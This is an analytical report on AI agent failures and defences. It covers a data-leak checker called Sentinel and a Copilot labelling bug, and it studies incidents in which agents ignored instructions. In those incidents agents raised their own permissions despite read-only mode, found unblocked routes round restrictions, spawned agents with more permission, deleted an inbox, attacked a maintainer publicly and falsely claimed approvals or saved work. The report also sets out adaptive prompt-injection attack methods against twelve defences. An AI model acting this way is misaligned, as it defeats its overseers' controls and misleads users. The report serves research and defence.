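The easiest remedy is to put the company's rules in the system prompt. Wu and Gong did this without telling the agents which files or people the rules applied to. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 (95.3%) to 122 (40.7%).

That is a large drop for agents that still couldn't see any labels. The rules probably made them more cautious with requests that looked doubtful on the surface. An agent given a rule about internal documents may be less likely to send a quarterly financial report to an outside partner, even if nobody has told it that the report is confidential. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a rule in only 15 of the 60 risky cases once it had the rules, but GPT-5.4 nano still did so in 51.

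This caution can also make an agent refuse things it should do. The researchers counted 17 violations in the 300 safe runs, almost the same as before, but that count doesn't measure how often the more cautious agents refused permitted requests. Caution also doesn't help much when nothing about the request looks doubtful. For example, a general rule about HR documents gives an agent little reason to suspect a file called "Team Reference Sheet".

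Wu and Gong also tested a filter that reads only visible content, looking for sums of money, percentages below 25% and words such as "salary", "pricing" and "breach". It classified 68.8% of the original 600 runs correctly. A filter that passed everything would have scored 49%, because about half of the runs contained no violation. Wu and Gong's filter wrongly blocked only 5 safe runs but missed 182 of the 304 violations. They meant it as a reference point for what can be detected from visible text. Commercial products for preventing data leaks can also read labels and other company records, so this result is little evidence of how well they work.

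### Sentinel's five steps

Wu and Gong's remedy, Sentinel, gives the missing facts to a separate program instead of the model. The program stores a graph of the company's people, documents, projects and groups. Each has properties, such as a person's role or a document's permitted audience, and the links between them record relationships, such as an employee's membership of a project. When the assistant tries to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, Sentinel intercepts the tool call and works through five steps.

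1. **Translate.** Sentinel converts the tool call into proposed changes to the graph. Sharing three files with David becomes three new lines, one from each file to him. Each line means that information would flow from that file to that person.
2. **Fork.** It makes a temporary copy of the graph. In practice it stores only the differences from the original, so the check takes no longer in a large company than in a small one.
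3. **Mutate.** It adds the three lines to the copy and leaves the real records alone.
4. **Check.** It tests the copy against seven rules. One of them allows information from an HR-only document to flow only to people in approved roles. The handbook and the set-up guide pass, but David is an engineer, so the line from the reference sheet to him breaks the rule.
5. **Decide.** Sentinel blocks the call, because this rule is one of four that always lead to a block. Breaking one of the other three, such as the rule against deleting an important email thread, leads to a request for clarification. If the call breaks no rule, it goes ahead.

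The decision covers the whole tool call, so if the assistant shares all three files at once, David doesn't get the handbook until the assistant tries again without the reference sheet.

Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. In one case, the user asks the agent to read an overview written for partners and an internal quarterly report, then email a combined summary to Tom, an outside contact. Sentinel allows both readings. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel draws a line to Tom from every document the agent has read in that session, and the line from the quarterly report breaks a rule. This method is crude because it would also block an email based only on the partner overview if the agent had already opened the quarterly report in that session.

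Sentinel classified 93.0% of the runs correctly. It blocked 267 of the 304 violations and wrongly flagged 5 safe runs. The 93.0% is an accuracy rate and the 40.7% for rules in the prompt is a violation rate, so they can't be compared directly, but Wu and Gong's counts allow a rough comparison. Across all 600 runs, the agents committed 304 violations with no remedy and 139 with rules in the prompt. Blocking everything the filter caught would have left 182 of those 304, and blocking everything Sentinel caught would have left 37. The prompt rules were unreliable, but they left fewer violations than the filter would have.

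The researchers applied Sentinel to records of finished runs, so these results don't show what an agent would do after being blocked. It might drop the restricted file or send the same information another way. Ten of Sentinel's 37 misses led to a request for clarification, which might have given a live user a chance to stop the action. Wu and Gong are sceptical of relying on confirmation in general, because the user often doesn't know which files are restricted either.

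### Violations nobody planned for, and records with gaps

Wu and Gong wrote the benchmark, chose its eight categories and designed Sentinel's rules to cover them, so a high score was partly to be expected. Their data also include a small test of how Sentinel handles violations they had not designed. It caught 262 of the 286 violations in the risky cases (92%), but only 5 of the 18 unexpected violations in the safe cases. The second sample is small, but the gap is wide, and a real company's agents would surely break rules in ways that no one had written a case for. Wu and Gong call for tests on cases written by other people.

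Sentinel also had a complete graph of the invented company. To test the effect of gaps, the researchers deleted people and documents from it at random, 50 times at each level. With 90% of the graph left, Sentinel caught 86.8% of violations on average, and only 65% in the worst trial. With half left, it caught 51.6%. Removing every label showing whether a person or document was internal or external reduced the share of violations caught to 40%, whereas removing the labels for permitted audiences reduced it only to 90%. This test starts from a perfect score, but Sentinel caught only 88% of violations in the main experiment, so the two evidently use different ways of counting. The rate of decline is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

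A real company's records also contain errors, which deleting entries doesn't imitate. If HR had forgotten to restrict the reference sheet, Sentinel would have let the assistant share it. Mistakes like this are common in file permissions. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company or group access that nobody has reviewed for years. Finding those files by hand used to take hours, which deterred most people, but an assistant makes them easy to find. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing important information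 to employees who should not have had it.

A checking program that trusted such permissions would approve these disclosures. Wu and Gong describe building the graph as an engineering job, because the data already exist in staff directories and document systems, but they also call getting enough of that data into the graph a central open problem. Deciding who should have access to each file may be harder, because no system can copy those decisions from outdated records.

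### When the label is right and the control fails

Accurate labels do not protect files and emails if the software that should act on them has a fault. Microsoft lets companies set a policy that keeps files and emails with chosen labels out of Copilot's answers. Copilot may still list a labelled email among its sources, but it should not use the contents. The policy has documented gaps. In April 2026, for example, it did not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. But it should have protected a recent email labelled confidential.

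Customers began reporting on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service notice in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. The notice is dated 3 February, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TechInformed reports that the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February, and that the public notices did not include the number of customers or emails involved.

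The harm seems to have been limited, because the emails were the user's own. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support site for NHS England, which told the BBC that no patient data had been exposed, Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*. Still, the companies had configured Microsoft's software to keep these emails from Copilot, and it had not done so.

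This failure differs from the one in the onboarding folder. The deciding fact was recorded correctly, and the model doesn't appear to have misjudged anything, since ordinary code was supposed to withhold the emails from it. Enforcing a rule in code rather than through the model protects an operator from the model's mistakes but not from programmers' mistakes. Sentinel would not have caught this failure, because it intervenes only when agents act through a tool, not when they read data or reply to the user.

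In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer covered it two weeks later. An administrator could have found the fault without waiting for an alert. After the fix, Office365ITPros tested Copilot Chat by sending an email labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The email would have been in the sender's Sent Items folder, so the same test in January should have exposed the fault.

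## Reports of chatbots and agents disregarding instructions

The assistants in Wu and Gong's tests broke rules they had never received, but users also report agents doing things they had explicitly been told not to do. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected such reports from the social network X, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. In most of these cases, the broken rule came from the person using the agent, often a software developer, rather than from a company's system prompt.

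### How a post became an incident

The researchers searched for posts that named an AI product, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts, which are better evidence than complaints about a conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. An inexpensive language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420.

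A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant the post showed the behaviour in a transcript or screenshot and an ordinary mistake was the less plausible explanation. The researchers told Claude to treat doubtful cases as ordinary mistakes and to exclude behaviour that users had deliberately caused, for example through jailbreaks. Claude gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and the researchers merged those that described the same event.

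Shaffer Shane and colleagues define "scheming" as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which could be a departure from the user's wishes without concealment, or concealment alone, because they thought either might be a precursor to something worse. The 698 incidents can therefore include an agent that openly deletes the wrong folder. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

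In the only incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do this. The agent attacked the maintainer publicly, so the case is more notable for the agent's persistence than for secrecy.

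To check Claude's scoring, two of the researchers' human reviewers rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70. That is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include plenty of clear examples. In the study itself, only about one in 200 of the posts Claude scored reached 5. If Claude wrongly passed just 0.2% of the posts that didn't qualify, it would have added about 365 false reports, or 40% of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule out that error rate.

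Merging the reports also left some errors. It worked well for the most widely shared story, combining 112 posts into one incident. But the researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although they described one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two others as later reports of events already on the list. They acknowledge that the true number of distinct incidents could be slightly higher or lower than 698.

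### What could explain a fivefold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. People choose what to post on X, so the rise could reflect a greater willingness to post about misbehaving AI. To check this, the researchers compared it with two measures of how much people were posting. Incidents rose much faster than the number of posts that passed the first filter, which grew 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction, which grew 1.3-fold.

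They also fitted a model in which the expected number of incidents per day grows in proportion to e^(βt), where t is the number of days since the start. Before adjusting for posting, β was 0.013, or growth of about 47% a month. When they added the two measures of posting to the model, β fell to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Over the 120 days between the first month and the last, the unadjusted rate multiplies incidents by about 4.8 and the adjusted rate by about 2.6. More posting may therefore account for a good part of the rise, but the adjusted estimate still shows a substantial increase.

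Neither measure accounts for how much people were using agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their email and other accounts, appeared in November 2025, and several more capable coding models followed during the study. If people gave agents five times as much work and agents failed at the same rate, incidents would also grow fivefold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and changes in the models' own tendencies as possible causes. They do not say how much each contributed to the rise, and could not have determined this from their data.

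Later counts suggest that the rise was not steady. The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Unless the observatory changed its methods, July was roughly back at the level of the month to 12 March, and June was well below it. Such large swings within a few months probably reflect new products and news coverage as well as any change in how models behave.

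### Scheming, or something plainer

A transcript shows what a model wrote and did, but seldom why. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the line between pursuing a different goal and being bad at following instructions "inherently blurred". They concede that misinterpreting instructions or failing to foresee consequences may better explain several of the most damaging incidents they collected.

A misread instruction seems to explain one of these incidents well. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, asked it to clear a cache. It ran a deletion command on the root of the user's D: drive instead of the project folder and wiped years of photographs and client work. In another incident, an agent that controlled cryptocurrency funds sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had talked it into a much smaller payment. An outsider had manipulated the agent, so this incident is closer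 to prompt injection than to scheming.

Some of the apparent lies can also be explained as errors. One report describes Claude writing a message that approved the deployment of a website, deploying it, and then attributing the approval to the user. Claude could have forged the approval, but it could also have mistaken its own text for an instruction, because a model reads its own words and the user's in one sequence. In another case, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that his suggested edits were in a review queue and gave him ticket numbers, but the queue did not exist. A model trained on human correspondence can generate a plausible customer-service reply without any plan to deceive, much as Air Canada's chatbot described a refund procedure that the airline did not have.

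Many of the reports end with the model "admitting" what it did when the user confronted it. These admissions add little evidence, because the user's accusation is by then part of the model's input, and the model is likely to apologize and accept it whether or not it is accurate. The model's written reasoning is somewhat better evidence, but the researchers advise caution with it too, because it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action.

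Other incidents are harder to explain as misunderstandings. OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file anyway. Another agent, blocked from deleting files one way, found an unblocked way to do it. A Gemini agent limited to planning reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make changes. Each agent encountered its restriction while working, so forgetting can't explain these cases. Training that rewards finished tasks still could, because it would lead an agent to treat a restriction as a technical problem to solve. Either way, the problem is the same for anyone relying on the restriction. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Engaging In Deceptive And Scheming Behaviour* (2026), OpenAI responded to the study by saying that Codex is designed to pause before higher-risk actions.

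Even a developer with full access to its own system may be unable to find the cause, and someone judging from a screenshot on X has much less evidence. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which software reset an agent's context, the text it was working from. The agent then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injections, but said it was uncertain.

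### How an instruction gets lost in a long session

An agent may disobey an instruction because, by the time it acts, the instruction has lost its influence on the model or disappeared from its input. This can happen even if the agent has no hidden goal and did not misread the instruction.

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can process at once. In an agent's session, the window has to hold the user's instructions, the agent's replies and everything its tools return. Suppose a user writes a 25-token instruction to ask before deleting anything, and the agent then opens 1,000 emails of 200 tokens each. The instruction is now one part in 8,000 of the input. The model has to pick it out from far more competing material, including emails that contain requests and the agent's own record of progress, although the instruction's influence doesn't shrink in proportion to its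 share of the text. Length alone made little difference in the NVIDIA tests of chat rules, but those conversations were much shorter than a session that works through an inbox.

When the context window fills up, many agent programs make room by compaction. The program has a model summarise the earlier part of the session, then replaces the original text with the summary. The summary inevitably leaves out some details. If it records that the user wants old email cleared but omits that she wants to approve each step first, the agent no longer has the approval instruction, so it isn't disregarding it when it proceeds without asking.

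Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail each time. The comparison is useful but understates the problem a little, because a JPEG slightly degrades the whole picture, while a compaction summary can keep nearly everything and drop the one sentence that mattered. The damage also depends on where the user put the rule. The contents of OpenClaw's memory file effectively survive compaction, but instructions typed into the chat don't have that protection.

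Compaction can also destroy work. In one of the incidents from X, Claude Opus 4.6 twice assured a user that it had saved files to disk, but they existed only in its context window, and the next compaction erased them.

### The inbox that an agent deleted

The incident behind those 112 posts is the best-known example. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to look at an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began clearing the inbox without asking. The screenshots that Willison describes show her telling it to stop, in different words, over about three minutes while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

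Yue explained on X that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This fits how compaction works and explains why the instruction worked only on the test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* rightly attributes the explanation to her, because it rests on her word, not on a published log of what the agent received.

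After the deletions, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Taken literally, that reply contradicts her account. But her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have said it remembered even if the rule was not in its input while it was deleting the emails.

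The other, more serious complication is that compaction may explain why the agent began, but it doesn't easily explain why it kept going, because Yue's orders to stop were new. The software may not have passed them to the model until the model finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a stop command built into its code, which responds to a plain "stop". Her messages were longer, and if that is why they failed, she was relying on the model to interpret her words when a fixed command would have bypassed it. Yue was not sure she had the whole explanation. She had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

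After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into its memory file. That should keep the rule in the agent's input through later compactions, but the model could still break it. A control outside the model that held every deletion until Yue pressed a button would have protected her inbox no matter what the summary left out. Some products, such as Claude Code, also run a separate check on each action an agent proposes.

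### Moderation in long conversations

A model's refusal to help with something harmful comes mainly from training, not from text in the conversation, so compaction can't remove it. But the refusal can still weaken. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a helpline at first, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

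A likely reason is that, in a long conversation, the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies. If it has agreed with a user for hundreds of messages, further agreement becomes the natural next reply, even when the user isn't attempting a jailbreak. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include a lawsuit, reported by Reuters, alleging that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs over a sustained period and linking those conversations to a murder-suicide. The harm is by far the gravest in their collection, but the allegations are unproven, and the researchers doubt that this is a straightforward example of scheming.

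In autumn 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The company said these models apply safety rules more consistently. The change depends on software detecting the distress, which may be difficult when it builds gradually and no single message is alarming.

### Incidents without a rate

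Field reports show that these failures happen outside laboratories, to people who weren't trying to cause them. The evidence for some cases is strong, including transcripts, named users and, in Yue's case, a detailed account from someone who knows the subject. But the reports can't show how often agents disregard instructions, because posts on X cover only an unknown fraction of the failures and don't show how many times people used an agent.

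Most failures are probably never reported publicly. An employee may be unable to share a transcript of confidential work, and many users won't notice that anything went wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also relies mostly on public reporting and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. But the failure rate could still be low if people run agents many millions of times a month.

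Benchmarks such as the simulated airline customers give exact failure rates, but for tasks that researchers invented. Companies that run agents have the logs needed to measure the rate in real use. A company could take a random sample of sessions in which a user told the agent to ask before acting, and count how many times it acted without asking. If the company also recorded each session's length and whether compaction had occurred, the sample would show how much of the problem comes from lost instructions.

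## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

A company can sample its logs to learn how often its agent loses an instruction, but it will learn much less about attacks, because few sessions contain one and future attackers may try something new. The company has to attack the system itself, or have a red team do so, to find out how well it resists attacks.

### Staging an injection

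The red team starts by choosing a goal for the attacker. Software must be able to check whether the attack achieved it, so "make the agent misbehave" is too vague, but "make the agent email a particular address" works.

The team then decides how much the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. An attacker with partial access can only submit text, but gets back the scores the model assigns to its possible outputs. An attacker with the least access sees only the finished reply or action. For an indirect injection, the team also decides where the attacker can write, such as in an incoming email or a shared file.

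Attacks need to be tested where success does no harm, and many researchers use AgentDojo, a public benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates services such as email, a calendar, Slack and travel booking, and gives the agent tools to use them. Each test pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks who is coming to a meeting, while the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. The red team plants its attack text in the calendar entry, which the agent has to open to answer the user. When the agent finishes, software checks whether the email was sent. AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, so a defence that stops attacks by blocking everything scores poorly on it.

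Attacks are hard to score reliably. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack, it sometimes raised its score without achieving the attacker's goal. They also warned against relying on another language model as the judge, since an attack can fool the judge too. They checked their successful attacks by hand.

### A fixed list and a loop

A static list of attacks, like the one supplied with AgentDojo, takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and lets researchers test two models on exactly the same attacks. But a defence's developers may have trained it on that list or something similar. It will then score well even if it has only learned to recognise familiar wording.

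An adaptive attack is a loop:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes some candidate texts.
2. **Score.** He runs them against the defended system and rates how close each came to the goal.
3. **Select.** He keeps the most promising ones.
4. **Revise.** He changes them in light of how the system responded, then scores the new versions.

A person can do all this by hand, or a program can do it automatically. Nasr and colleagues' search program used one language model to propose texts and another to rate the results from 1 to 10. The ratings matter because a result marked only "failed" gives the program nothing to improve on. The researchers also trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. On one defence, they tried a method that uses the target model's internals, although they consider such methods unreliable for language models.

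Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows the defence he faces. Researchers who built defences for image-recognition systems learned to test them this way about a decade ago, after simple attacks had repeatedly broken published methods. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models have forgotten this lesson.

### Results for the twelve defences

The paper appeared in October 2025. Its 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other institutions. They chose twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and for each one picked the attack they thought most likely to break it.

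| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a passage to the prompt, optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
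| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections, including in agents | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifies text as an attack or not | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as an attack or not | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as an attack or not | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from doing a secret test task | Every case tested |
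| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 89% |

The researchers used several benchmarks, so the rows aren't a ranking. The results for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the four filters and MELON come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. A scenario counts as a success for the attacker if the search found a working text within 800 queries, so 99% is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, not the share of hostile messages that worked.

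The paper's most striking contrast between static and adaptive attacks is for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the three defences that only change the prompt. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the underlying model. Each cell in the next table gives the static success rate, then the adaptive one.

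| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 35%, 100% | 5%, 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 28%, 99% | 1%, 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 25%, 100% | 4%, 99% |
| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 1%, 61% | 0%, 64% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of static attacks from 30% to 28%, so even the easy test had shown little benefit. The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a filter that did nothing would have got a perfect score against them on that model.

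Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences make agents no more robust. That fits three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the adaptive success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget would overcome that model's resistance, which is plausible but untested. Some of the drop may be luck, because they ran the search only once per scenario and results vary between runs.

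PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but the attacker still succeeded in 71% of the scenarios. It also cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard only reduced that share to 72%, but it did little to stop the attacker.

### Did the attackers have too much help?

A company could reply that few criminals would go to this much trouble. Nasr and colleagues set aside the resources an attack would need, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their trained attacker received the method section of each defence's paper and ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each example. The search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service might not reveal.

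But the search didn't need many queries. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Information about the defence helped but wasn't essential. On Llama, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence and in 95% with full details.

The researchers also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo agents without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, and every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, an advantage outsiders usually lack.

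On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attacked, the contestants together broke all of them and the program broke 69%. This gap overstates the difference in skill, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario and the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program did.

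The objection about unrealistic help applies more to some products than to others. Someone planning to attack a bank's customers through the description field of a payment could open an account at the same bank, practise on his own assistant, and send a customer only the version that worked. An outsider can't practise like this on an assistant that only a company's employees can use. He might still practise on the underlying model if he can guess which one it is, but he won't know the company's system prompt or filters.

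### One defence at a time

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so their main results don't measure a layered system. They say their attacks also succeeded when they combined several guardrails, but give no separate figures for those combinations.

Their data do include one simple kind of layering. MetaSecAlign is itself a trained defence, so an attacker must beat two defences when it runs behind a filter or MELON. The comparison below shows the effect of adding the second defence, with the median number of queries before the first successful attack in brackets.

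| Outside defence | On ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | On MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |
| PromptGuard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |

The trained model barely changed how often the attacker eventually succeeded, except with MELON, but the attacker needed two to six times as many queries. These query figures are based on medians that exclude scenarios the attacker never broke. The extra queries help an operator who notices repeated failures and blocks the sender, but they don't help against an attacker who has already rehearsed elsewhere.

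These pairs are also a weak test of layering, because both defences in each pair depend on models reading the same hostile text. The researchers left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the design of those systems would defeat most of the attacks. Such systems suit a narrower range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one has yet run an independent adaptive test of defences enforced in code on the same scale.

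### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Thousands of people had attacked AI agents in Gray Swan's online arena, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred.

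If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured figure for a hundred attempts, 63.0%, is far lower because some scenarios are harder than others. If scenario i has its own chance pᵢ per attempt, the reported figure for k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. For a given average chance per attempt, that figure falls as the chances become more unequal across scenarios.

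All three results are close to what we would see if attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. A single attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten 34% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 63% of the time. Real scenarios are surely more varied than this, but the pattern suggests that an operator should look for the particular situations in which its agent is weak, since a low average can hide them.

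These attempts were also not adaptive. Gray Swan replayed attacks from a fixed pool, so a hundred attempts meant drawing more attacks from the pool, without revising any that failed. Anthropic separately ran an adaptive test of the same model on coding tasks, with extended reasoning switched on. The attack success rates were lower, at 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. The two tests used different scenarios, so the lower rates don't mean that adapting made the attacker weaker.

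### The 2026 figures

Anthropic has since stopped using Gray Swan's older benchmark because Anthropic's models were scoring at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models also score at or near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests, and describes a model that OpenAI trained to find new attacks.

The replacement for the older benchmark also comes from a public contest, which Gray Swan ran with several developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an agent could do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files, and 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Anthropic reports these results in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column shows what 15 independent attempts would give if all scenarios were equally hard.

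| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the comparison doesn't obviously favour it, because it tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. A more important limitation is that the contestants developed these attacks against other models, and nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded.

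Anthropic also tested coding agents against an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 used extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying. The successes were again uneven, since about 27 scenarios would have been broken if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success. In a similar test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, every success against Opus 5 came from one scenario out of 14.

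Anthropic then repeated the coding test with a second layer that inspects tool output and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The attacker's success rate fell to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios it broke fell to 4. The layer made no clear difference for Claude Mythos 5, for which the attacker broke 8 scenarios without it and 11 with it. The benefit of a second layer appears to depend on its quality. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test of its browser extension with Opus 4.5, an internal attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts on the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

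Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the system's details and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These limits apply to an attacker who has to guess blindly, but someone who can rehearse on his own account avoids both. The coding attacker was also weaker in one respect than the most determined real attacker, because Gray Swan had trained it on earlier models before using it against Opus 5.

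Results from different system cards are a poor guide to progress over time. In the adaptive coding test in Opus 4.5's own card, attacks on the model succeeded 10.0% of the time. In a later version of the test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%). The newer model might be weaker, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would also explain the difference. The July card compares models under the same conditions, and there attacks succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8, far more than against Opus 5.

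A very low attack success rate can also be too reassuring. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher in practice, because attackers won't choose their situations at random.

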